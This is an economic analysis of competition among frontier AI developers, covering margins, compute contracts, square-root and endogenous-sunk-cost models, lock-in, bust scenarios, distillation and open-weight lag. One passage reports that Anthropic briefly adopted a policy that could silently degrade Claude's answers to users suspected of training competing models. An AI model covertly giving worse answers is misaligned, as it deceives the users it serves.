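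The title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher figure. If serving customers cost 15% of revenue, it took about $2.5 billion of the third quarter's compute spending and left $7.3 billion for training and research. If it cost 45%, the split would be $7.6 billion and $2.2 billion. In the first case, most of the compute spending is a fixed cost, which puts a rival with fewer customers at a severe disadvantage, while in the second, most of it grows with sales.

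### Equal training costs, different sales

Two hypothetical firms show why the split matters. Each spends $5 billion on training. The larger sells 4 billion units of a million tokens each, and the smaller sells 1 billion. A firm's average cost per unit is its training cost divided by the number of units it sells, plus the cost of serving one unit.

| Average cost per unit | Larger firm | Smaller firm |
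|---|---|---|
| Training only | $1.25 | $5.00 |
| With serving at $2 | $3.25 | $7.00 |
| With serving at $20 | $21.25 | $25.00 |
| With serving at $20, but $30 for half of the larger firm's units | $26.25 | $25.00 |

The larger firm's average cost is $3.75 lower than the smaller firm's in each of the first three rows. The smaller firm's average cost is therefore more than double its rival's when serving is cheap, but only 18% higher when serving costs $20. It could make up that 18% with a more efficient model or a speciality that customers value. Long reasoning at answer time makes serving more expensive, which reduces the larger firm's percentage advantage.

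In the last row, chips are scarce, and the larger firm's size puts it at a disadvantage because it has to rent half its capacity at a higher price to meet demand. Something similar happened to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when $5 billion of its compute, about half of the quarter's compute bill, was under short-term commitments. These cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts, according to the filing Rijo quotes, and Anthropic named them as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss.

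But scarcity can also favor a developer that reserved chips years ahead, because it pays the old price while a newcomer has to rent at the current one or wait. By early November Anthropic had signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Sacra puts the part due within 12 months at $69.8 billion.

These contracts make it harder to separate fixed costs from marginal ones. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026. But of the $630 billion in contracts that Tully examined, 70% by value were non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay for that capacity whether or not anyone uses it. Renting spared Anthropic the cost of buying data centres but exposed it to this risk, which a small company could hardly persuade a supplier to share.

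A shortage of chips also makes training cost more than the developer is billed. Chips that are training the next model can't serve paying customers, so the cost of a training run includes the lost sales.

### How much a firm should want to spend

So far the training bill has been a given, but a developer chooses it. Hao and Merrill ask what choice would maximise profit. In their model a firm picks the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the number of tokens to sell, T:

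profit = T × (ω f(q) − δT) − (6ND + 2NT) / E

The first part is revenue. The price rises with the model's quality, q, and falls as the firm sells more tokens, and ω and δ set the strength of the two effects. The second part is cost, where E is the number of operations a dollar buys. Training takes six operations per parameter for each training token, and serving takes two per parameter for each token sold, so a larger model costs more to train and more to run for every customer. This part leaves out the cost of training data. Quality depends on whichever of N and D is the bottleneck, so a sensible firm expands both together.

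The function f describes what quality is worth to buyers. Hao and Merrill assume that each potential customer finds the product useless below some minimum quality, and they use a number, γ, to describe how those minimums are spread out. At γ = −1, the price buyers will pay rises linearly with quality. At γ = 0, each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price, so returns diminish.

If compute is the limit and γ is 0, Hao and Merrill's upper bound allows N and D each to grow in proportion to E. When a dollar buys twice as many operations, the firm might double N and D, which takes four times the operations and costs twice as much. Solving the profit formula directly for this case gives much slower growth, with the most profitable training bill rising roughly as the logarithm of E. The bill still rises because the firm spends the savings from better chips on a larger model and more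 training.

The result reverses if a firm has only a fixed amount of useful data. The optimal amount to spend on training then grows with the square of the amount of data and falls as chips improve, so capital would gradually become less of a barrier and access to new data would matter more.

Hao and Merrill also compared the model with the industry's actual spending. If γ = 0, developers are spending more than would maximise profit. The spending trend is rational only if γ is about −0.77, meaning that buyers' willingness to pay hardly diminishes as quality improves, and only if compute is the limit and hardware keeps improving. Hao and Merrill inferred that value by working out what demand would make the spending rational, not by measuring demand, and developers may simply be too optimistic.

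They may also be responding to each other. Hao and Merrill modelled a monopolist to study scaling without the effects of competition, so their model isn't evidence that AI tends towards monopoly. A monopolist that trains a slightly worse AI model sells a little less, whereas a firm with rivals may lose most of its customers, so it has a reason to spend more than the formula gives. Rivals also reduce what that spending earns. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

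## Estimating how many frontier developers the market can pay for

The number of frontier developers that can survive depends on how large the fixed cost of training is compared with total sales, and on how much of those sales each firm keeps after competing with the others. Even if training costs each firm billions, the market can support many firms if customers spend enough to cover all their training bills.

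### One developer's costs against two

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Goldstein and Salib give the formal test. Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q, and let two firms divide that quantity into Q₁ and Q₂. The market is a natural monopoly if, however they divide it,

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Economists call such costs subadditive. If each firm pays F to train a model and c to answer each query, answering Q queries costs F + cQ with one firm and 2F + cQ with two. The second firm adds F to the total, however small F is. Mobile phone games also have subadditive costs, so subadditivity is weak evidence of how many firms will survive.

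The legal scholar Tejas Narechania applied the test to AI before ChatGPT existed. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), Narechania reasoned that the average cost of a query keeps falling as a system answers more of them, but conceded that competition between software firms wastes less than competition between utilities would, because developing software costs little compared with building power plants and a grid. Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman were more concerned about large general-purpose models in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They expected that in many fields "only one or a few" would emerge for each class of application, such as text or images. In a later interview, TalksOnLaw's *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, Narechania made the much weaker claim that rising costs might lead to a natural oligopoly instead.

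Goldstein and Salib reply that high fixed costs aren't enough to create a natural monopoly. A ping-pong ball factory would be one if it could meet world demand, but if it fills up first, a second firm may be able to build the next factory just as cheaply. AI has no obvious equivalent of a full factory, because a developer can copy a trained model onto any number of chips. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic has paid extra for them, but splitting the market wouldn't relieve the shortage. Two developers would need about as many chips in total as one serving the same customers. On cost alone, Narechania seems to be right.

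The test assumes that both firms sell the same thing, though. Goldstein and Salib point out that a customer may prefer Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and keep paying for both. One firm then can't serve the whole market with one product, whatever its costs. *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 RAND study by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk, therefore examines how similar the products are, along with economies of scale, sunk costs, network effects (where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it) and economies of scope (savings from spreading one cost over several product lines). AI has economies of scope because the same model can edit an essay, plan a holiday and debug a program. A firm that specializes in one of those tasks has to compete with a firm that has already paid for its model with revenue from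 the others.

The RAND study separately lists the social harms of monopoly: high prices, poor quality, limited availability and little innovation. It makes sense to keep these apart from the cost test, because even if one developer could serve everybody most cheaply, it might not pass on the savings. Goldstein and Salib also think the innovation from rivalry is currently worth more than the duplicated training. McNish (2026), in the *Vermont Law Review*, criticises the strict definition as too narrow, saying it has turned natural monopoly into a theoretical "unicorn", and proposes a five-part test to replace it.

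### Setting the fixed cost against demand

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, saw a tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models when GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors. A year later, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. They still thought the number of firms a market of a given size can support "is shrinking fast" because costs were rising so quickly. But the market was growing too, and they didn't know whether it would grow faster than costs.

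Goldstein and Salib are more confident. They argue that what matters is the ratio of fixed costs to demand, and use OpenAI as an example. Training GPT-5 may have cost around $1 billion and serving its users perhaps $5 billion, while they expected the company's revenue to exceed $13 billion in 2025. They conclude that an upfront cost of $1 billion is not a barrier in a market with this much revenue.

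Goldstein and Salib are right to look at the ratio, but their figure for the fixed cost is far too low. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and one training run plus the cost of serving users accounts for only $6 billion of that. They acknowledge the industry's losses in a footnote and attribute them mainly to investment in research and growth. Some of that spending could stop once the market matures, but research can't stop for long, because a developer that gave it up would soon be selling an outdated model. If staying at the frontier requires a new model every few months, the whole programme of research and training is a fixed cost.

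Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how large that programme is. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent between $2.2 billion and $7.3 billion on compute for training and research. That was 13% to 43% of its revenue, compared with about 8% in Goldstein and Salib's example. Anthropic came close to breaking even that quarter, so the market can evidently pay for at least one programme of this size. How many more it could pay for depends on how competition divides the money.

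### The square-root rule

The simplest model comes from the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' quantities as given, and the price settles at whatever level sells everything. Suppose customers spend a fixed total, S, so that the price is S/Q. When a firm sells one more unit, it gains the price of that unit but slightly lowers the price of everything else it sells. With N identical firms, each stops expanding when

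(S / Q) × (1 − 1/N) = c

The price therefore exceeds the serving cost c, and the difference is 1/N of the price. Each firm takes in S/N and keeps one Nth of that, or S/N², to pay its fixed cost. New firms enter until the amount left over only just covers F:

S / N² = F, so N = √(S / F)

If customers spend $100 billion a year and each firm's fixed cost is $1 billion, the market supports ten firms. Each sells $10 billion worth and keeps 10% of it, which just covers its fixed cost. If the fixed cost is $10 billion, the market supports only three. The number of firms grows with the square root of spending because each entrant takes customers from the others and also drives down the price, so spending has to quadruple for the number of firms to double.

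The number of firms, N, stays the same when F and S grow at the same rate and falls when F grows faster. If fixed costs grew 2.4-fold a year, the historical rate for the largest training runs, while customers' spending doubled each year, N would shrink by about 9% a year and halve in seven or eight years.

Spending on generative AI has so far grown faster than the cost of training runs. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the generative AI market in 2023, and You and Bye cite one of almost $200 billion a year for August 2026. The two estimates may not cover the same products, but taken at face value they mean that the market grew more than sixtyfold in about three years, while training runs would have become roughly 14 times as expensive. By the square-root rule, the market could then support about twice as many firms, whereas Korinek and Vipra feared that it would support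 fewer.

The number of frontier developers the market can pay for today depends mostly on which costs count as fixed. The table uses an assumed $200 billion in annual spending and four times Anthropic's third-quarter costs.

| Annual fixed cost per developer | Amount | Firms supported |
|---|---|---|
| One training run, at Goldstein and Salib's figure | $1 billion | 14.1 |
| Compute for training and research, low estimate | $9 billion | 4.7 |
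| Compute for training and research, high estimate | $29 billion | 2.6 |
| The high estimate plus all staff, sales and other costs | $52 billion | 2.0 |

The first row is too optimistic, and the last is too pessimistic, since sales staff and some other costs grow with the business. The middle two rows leave room for two to four whole firms, which is close to what observers see. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant developers. But this agreement isn't strong evidence for the model, because a range of two to four would fit many concentrated industries. The $200 billion also includes spending that never reaches frontier developers. If only half of the $200 billion reached them, every number in the last column would be about 30% lower.

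In this formula, a safety rule adds its compliance cost to F. An extra $20 million a year added to $9 billion would reduce the number of firms by about 0.1%. A rule would need to cost each developer billions, or forbid something outright, to matter as much as training costs do at the frontier.

The Cournot model also assumes fairly mild competition. In Bertrand competition, which is harsher, firms selling identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of serving customers. That leaves nothing to pay for training, so only one firm can survive. Korinek and Vipra thought AI was close to this in 2024, when observers believed that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. The products were also close substitutes. In blind comparisons, users preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time.

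Fierce price competition is therefore poor evidence that many firms will survive. Goldstein and Salib cite it as evidence, noting that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) likewise reports that an OECD index of language-model prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Prices may have fallen because serving models became cheaper, in which case developers may be keeping as large a share of their revenue as before. But if prices fell because margins shrank, some developers won't be able to pay for their next model.

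Margins have probably recovered since 2024. Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin range from 44% to 85%, far above what Bertrand competition would produce. Cournot's model may also suit AI better because developers commit to chips long before they set prices. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms which first build capacity and then compete on price can reach exactly the outcome Cournot predicted.

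### When developers choose the size of the bill

The square-root rule treats F as set by technology, but in some industries firms choose it. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, distinguished the unavoidable cost of setting up a plant from endogenous sunk costs, such as advertising and research, which firms increase to beat their rivals on quality. He compared twenty food and drink industries across six countries. In products like salt and sugar, where advertising hardly matters, larger markets could be much less concentrated. In heavily advertised products, a few firms dominated even the largest markets, because a larger market made it worth spending more on advertising.

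To see why, suppose that fixed cost rises as quality to the power g. Making a product 1% better then raises the fixed cost by g percent. Customers buy whatever gives them the most quality per dollar, and firms compete as in Cournot's model. If one firm's quality is r times that of its N − 1 identical rivals, its share of customers' spending is

s = 1 − 1 / (1/(N − 1) + r)

and it keeps S × s² after paying to serve them. With equal quality, r is 1 and s is 1/N, which gives the earlier result of S/N². Starting from there, a firm that improves its product by 1% keeps about 2(N − 1)²/N percent more. With three firms that is 2.7%, and with seven it is 10.3%, because a small firm has more of its rivals' customers to win compared with the few it already has.

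The improvement also raises the firm's fixed cost by g percent. Free entry has already made the fixed cost equal to the amount the firm keeps, so further improvement stops paying when the two percentages match:

2(N − 1)² / N = g

Dividing by two and multiplying out gives

N + 1/N − 2 = g / 2

The number of firms no longer depends on the size of the market, S. If customers spend ten times as much, each firm spends ten times as much on quality, and there are no more firms than before. This holds once the market is large enough for firms to compete on quality. In a small market, firms pay only the minimum cost of entry, and the square-root rule applies.

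Solving the equation gives 2 firms when g is 1, about 2.6 when g is 2 and about 6.9 when g is 10. When g is high, quality becomes expensive very quickly, so firms stop trying to outspend each other sooner and more of them can afford to stay. When g is low, a firm can pull ahead fairly cheaply and its rivals have to respond, so spending rises until only two or three are left.

Connecting g to the scaling laws requires a further assumption about what buyers value, so the next table is an illustration, not a forecast. It treats fixed cost as proportional to training compute. The second row uses the earlier 50-step job, assuming that ten times the compute raises the success rate from 22% to 61% and that customers pay in proportion to success. The last three rows measure quality as one divided by the loss.

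| What buyers pay for | g | Firms supported |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the compute is worth twice as much | 1 | 2.0 |
| Success on the 50-step job | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Lower loss above the floor, Chinchilla values | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Lower loss above the floor, a recent model family | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Lower loss, 2020 formula | 20 | 11.9 |

The same technology can therefore support two frontier developers or eleven. In this model, the most extreme feature of the scaling laws, the huge amount of compute needed for a small drop in error, makes room for more firms, even though Amodei attributes concentration to those laws. Buyers who pay a lot for small improvements reduce the number. Amodei's conclusion is plausible if most AI spending goes on long, unsupervised tasks, but not if most of it goes on summarising emails.

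Sutton's model is also a problem for Goldstein and Salib's argument. They treat a low ratio of fixed cost to demand as a fact about the industry, but in Sutton's model firms choose how much to spend on fixed costs, and a growing market gives them reason to raise that spending to match. In equilibrium, each firm in a market of N firms spends 1/N of its revenue on fixed costs. A developer spending a thirteenth of its revenue, as in Goldstein and Salib's example, would be in a market of 13 firms. Anthropic's fixed-cost share of 13% to 43% would imply roughly two to eight firms. These bounds are loose, partly because real developers differ in size and some are losing money.

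The model leaves out the possibility that different customers prefer different products, which would leave room for more firms. It also assumes that a firm can match the leaders' quality only by spending as much as they do, but fast followers may have found a cheaper way.

### Does user data lock in a leader?

The estimate so far assumes that every firm has the same chance to win customers. Narechania argues that the firm that starts with the most users will keep them, because their queries and reactions provide fresh training data, which improves the product and attracts more users. The leader "may gain an insurmountable lead" because it sees data from real customers before anyone else does. If that were right, a market that could pay for five developers might still end up with one.

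The last few years are hard to reconcile with this. Goldstein and Salib recall that Google looked like the obvious winner in 2017 because it had the money, the computers and the research behind today's language models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic then overtook it. OpenAI had by far the most users when Anthropic passed it in revenue in 2026. User data may have given Google and OpenAI an advantage, but it didn't stop competitors from overtaking them.

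The advantage may also be small. Goldstein and Salib argue that each extra user's data adds less than the previous user's and can even do harm. They see the sycophancy of a 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as a sign of too much training on what users like. Their main point is that developers now improve models mostly through reinforcement learning in environments that engineers build. These environments contain hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and a developer can make more of them without any customers. Korinek and Vipra take user feedback more seriously, but they also say it isn't the main source of improvement.

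This reply works against the data argument but strengthens the cost argument. If developers build environments instead of collecting user data, they swap something that came free with popularity for another fixed cost, which a firm with more sales can bear more easily.

User data could also become important again. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model learning an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. They doubt this person would be a "user" in the usual sense, since the developer might have to pay for the help. Even so, a developer whose agents already work inside thousands of companies would arrange such lessons more easily than one with no customers.

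*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of lock-in, which doesn't require the model to improve. In its scenario, a company builds an application on one developer's AI model, and a rival developer arrives later. By running the application, the company learns the model's strengths and typical failures, which makes adapting the next version cheaper. Much of that knowledge is useless with the rival's model.

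The first developer chooses its price and how open to be, meaning how much technical information and how many tools it publishes. Openness helps the customer now, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt later. When both developers charge the same low price in the second period, the customer stays if

k × Q₁ ≥ η₁

where Q₁ is how much the customer invested in its application in the first period, k is how much cheaper that experience makes the next adaptation, and η₁ is how open the developer was. When k is small, the developer does best to charge a high price, publish everything and let the customer go, a strategy Xu and colleagues call "Harvest". At higher values it keeps the price high but publishes less ("Defend"). When k is higher still, it cuts the price so that the customer builds up more experience, and can then afford to be somewhat more open again ("Dominate").

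Despite that last name, the model has only one customer, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that any of the strategies leads to dominance of the whole market. Different customers could become tied to different developers. This lock-in would protect existing developers against a newcomer, which must persuade customers to abandon what they have learned, but it wouldn't help the largest developer drive out the rest. Lock-in is also weaker in an extension of the model where the customer can reuse part of its experience after switching. No one seems to have measured k for real companies. Xu and colleagues suggest giving teams different amounts of practice with one model and then comparing what it costs them to adapt it to new tasks.

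### What a financial bust would change

All these models estimate how many firms customers can pay for, but some of today's developers can also draw on investors or income from other businesses. OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion in 2025, and Meta can fund its AI work from advertising. While that money lasts, there can be more developers than the models predict.

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, compares AI with the railways and warns that after a crash the dominant companies could absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first. In the railway crash of 1873, the failure of Jay Cooke's bank bankrupted more than a hundred American railroads and set off a five-year depression (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*).

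West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. If the equipment lasts five years, the 2026 purchases alone will cost $140 billion annually, before electricity and staff. Some of the equipment will do ordinary cloud work, but $140 billion is still a lot to recover from a generative AI market of perhaps $200 billion, and next year's purchases will add to it. West also cites a Morgan Stanley projection that the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash.

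Korinek and Vipra base their account of how a shake-out would work on the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms enter and accept losses because each hopes to be the one that survives. Eventually the losses become unsustainable, and the one or few firms left charge monopoly prices. Something like this has already happened on a small scale, without a crash. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played an important part in all three.

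A crash needn't favour today's leading developers, though. Anthropic can't cancel most of its compute contracts, so a sudden fall in demand could hurt it more than a smaller rival that owes less. Google and Microsoft, with large profits from other businesses, would be better placed to buy struggling developers. Bankruptcies would also put a lot of cheap chips on the market, which might let new firms enter. And if all the survivors cut their research budgets, it would cost less to keep up with them. In Cournot's model, if a bust reduced S and F by the same proportion, the market could support as many firms as before. Wheeler's worry is more convincing for the years just after a crash, when independent developers have sold themselves and investors are reluctant to fund replacements.

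Refusing bailouts in a bust could also make it harder to block mergers. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer sees signs of a speculative bubble and urges governments to prepare to refuse the companies a rescue. Refusing would spare taxpayers but leave failing developers looking for a buyer. American regulators could normally challenge a purchase by a rival. If a firm with 16% of the market bought one with 10%, the HHI would rise by 320 points, more than three times the increase that draws suspicion in a concentrated market. But merger law makes an exception for a failing company that can find no other reasonable buyer, and more companies would qualify after a crash.

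## Checking how fast followers catch up and what open weights change

Goldstein and Salib rest much of their case on fast followers, developers that match a frontier model some months later and usually at lower cost. They grant that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but argue that training an equally good one six months later is cheap. Better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, by the estimate they use. The scaling curve also means that a developer can spend far less if it settles for a slightly worse model. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, they write, a rival could have built a second railway a few years after the first and competed with it on price.

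### What waiting saves

Halving the required compute every eight months saves too little in half a year to support this argument. After t months, a follower needs 2^(−t/8) of the original compute, which is 59% after six months and one eighth after two years. If a model took $2 billion of compute, matching it six months later would take almost $1.2 billion.

The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates suggest faster progress. Epoch AI's best guess, which also covers later stages of training, is that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. The table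 shows how much of the original compute a follower would still need at each rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 71% | 59% | 12.5% |
| 10-fold | 46% | 32% | 1% |
| 16-fold | 40% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 60-fold | 26% | 13% | 0.03% |

The $2 billion bill drops to about $630 million in six months at Epoch AI's rate, and to about $260 million at MIRI's higher rate. These estimates support Goldstein and Salib's argument much better than the estimate they cite, although few companies can spend even $260 million on a model that will soon be out of date.

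All these rates are uncertain. For each level of capability, MIRI fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, gives 60-fold. MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of such comparisons could produce an estimated improvement of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year.

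Better algorithms may also save a small follower less compute than the average suggests. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the measured efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger.

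Some followers have nevertheless done better than the trend. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier, scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute. A tenfold annual fall accounts for a threefold saving over that period, so Moonshot must have found another factor of nearly four somewhere else. (Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, so the real factor could be quite different.)

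### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5 million

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, changed many people's minds about followers. DeepSeek said training it cost just over $5 million, while OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, a weaker model. Goldstein and Salib describe V3 as arriving a year after GPT-4 at a tenth of the cost. By their own figures, the cost was closer to a twentieth, and the interval was 21 months.

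A cost that halves every eight months would have fallen from $100 million to about $16 million over 21 months. Cottier and colleagues' lower estimate for GPT-4's final run, $40 million, would have fallen to about $6.5 million, not far from what DeepSeek reported for V3. V3 therefore departed less from the existing trend than many people thought, although it was also a better model than GPT-4.

Grogan lists the techniques that made V3 cheap. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and hardware. DeepSeek published these methods, so both followers and leaders can use them.

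The $5 million excludes the research DeepSeek needed to find such a cheap recipe. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this in a footnote. They reply that OpenAI's published figure also omits research costs, and that anyone can now use DeepSeek's work to train a model at V3's level for about $5 million. The first reply is fair. The second is true, but a model at the level of 2024 isn't worth much today, and a company that wants to stay only a few months behind the leaders has to keep doing research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

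In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Grogan attributes the cost of under $6 million to R1, compares it with Amodei's forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion per run, and calls the result a "structural refutation" of the idea that high costs protect the leaders. But this compares the cost of matching an existing model with a forecast of the cost of new ones. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's o1, which R1 roughly matched. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, a large reduction but far smaller than the roughly thousandfold gap in Grogan's comparison.

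R1 affected other developers' decisions more than customers' decisions. Several Chinese companies began releasing their weights, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek. AI shares fell sharply and soon recovered. But according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis, hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this changed only in the summer of 2026, when open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Stanford HAI (2026) found that the gap between open and closed models reopened during 2025 after briefly closing in 2024.

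### Copying the leaders, and their attempts to stop it

Followers often have far fewer resources than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that such companies can close a tenfold gap by inventing better methods, because the leaders can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does.

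Copying published or rumoured methods helps followers more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release, and several companies had reasoning models within months of o1. But leaders can copy from followers too, most easily when the followers publish their weights. A follower that understood a new method the day it came out would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

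Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is probably the most useful shortcut. Among smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family trained on R1's outputs, the largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 62% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 72% for R1 itself. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 34%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, even the smallest scored 84%, compared with R1's 97%. How well distillation works therefore depends a lot on the skill. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap in compute by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

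The leaders have tried to prevent distillation of their models. Gupta describes a June 2026 letter in which Anthropic told US senators that operators connected to Alibaba had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts in 44 days. If the allegation is right, each account averaged only 26 exchanges a day, about as many as a busy ordinary customer might have. The total could still be more than enough for distillation. Distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and at 1,000 tokens per exchange the operators would have collected almost 29 billion.

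In the same year, Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. It reversed the policy after researchers objected, as Konwinski recounts. The US government has considered sanctions against Chinese developers over distillation, and Amodei has asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", according to Axios. Signatories to the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights instead called distillation "a widely used technique" and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

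A successful crackdown would make catching up slower and more expensive. Some of the resulting concentration would come from the leaders' terms of service and government enforcement, not just from the economics of scaling. The leaders could reply that nobody will fund the development of a frontier model if rivals can copy it at once, which is the usual argument for patents. They can also limit copying without any law by keeping their strongest models to themselves or selling them only to chosen customers.

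### How far behind open models are

The newest measurement of the lag is from 3 December 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the time from when a proprietary model on public sale first reached a given score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. The table combines some of these lags with averages from Epoch AI and from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person.

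| Date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Average on Epoch AI's capabilities index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Average on the same index since January (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Summer 2026 | Kimi K3 at release (Raschka) | 95 days |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release (Raschka) | 64 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best open model (Raschka) | 93 days |

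Goldstein and Salib's figure of six months is, if anything, too long for the best open models on general tests. The lag has no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, almost the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro more than two years later. The lag also depends a lot on when you measure it, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

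In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* arrived at that date by extending a line of best fit on a single benchmark until the gap between open-source and frontier models reached zero, though it warned that one benchmark might not give the whole picture. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind the frontier.

Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about open models. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models match the first leading closed model of each era in about half the time it took in the era before. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which began the latest era. But this trend rests on only three eras and on a judgement about when each began. If the latest era had started with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher than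 Opus 4.5 on their tests, the wait would have been six months. They also measure the time taken to match a fixed model. Followers could match each model sooner and still be just as far behind the newest one if the leaders have sped up too. According to the same analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days between them, compared with an average of 213 days in the first era.

The lag is longer for some skills and some customers. Britain's AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure in October. The best American open model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a customer that can't use Chinese models waits about twice as long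 as one that can.

Followers may also be further behind the leaders' unreleased models than behind their released ones. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Epoch AI expects developers to increasingly use their strongest private models to speed up their own research. That could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stays the same.

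### What a lead of a few months is worth

The cost of training determines who can enter the market, and the price of use determines what they can earn. Both are falling. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been dropping about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower fall of five to ten times a year, and also reports that running the leading models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year over the same period. For models at GPT-4's level, Mozilla reports a 60-fold fall in 45 months, or about threefold a year.

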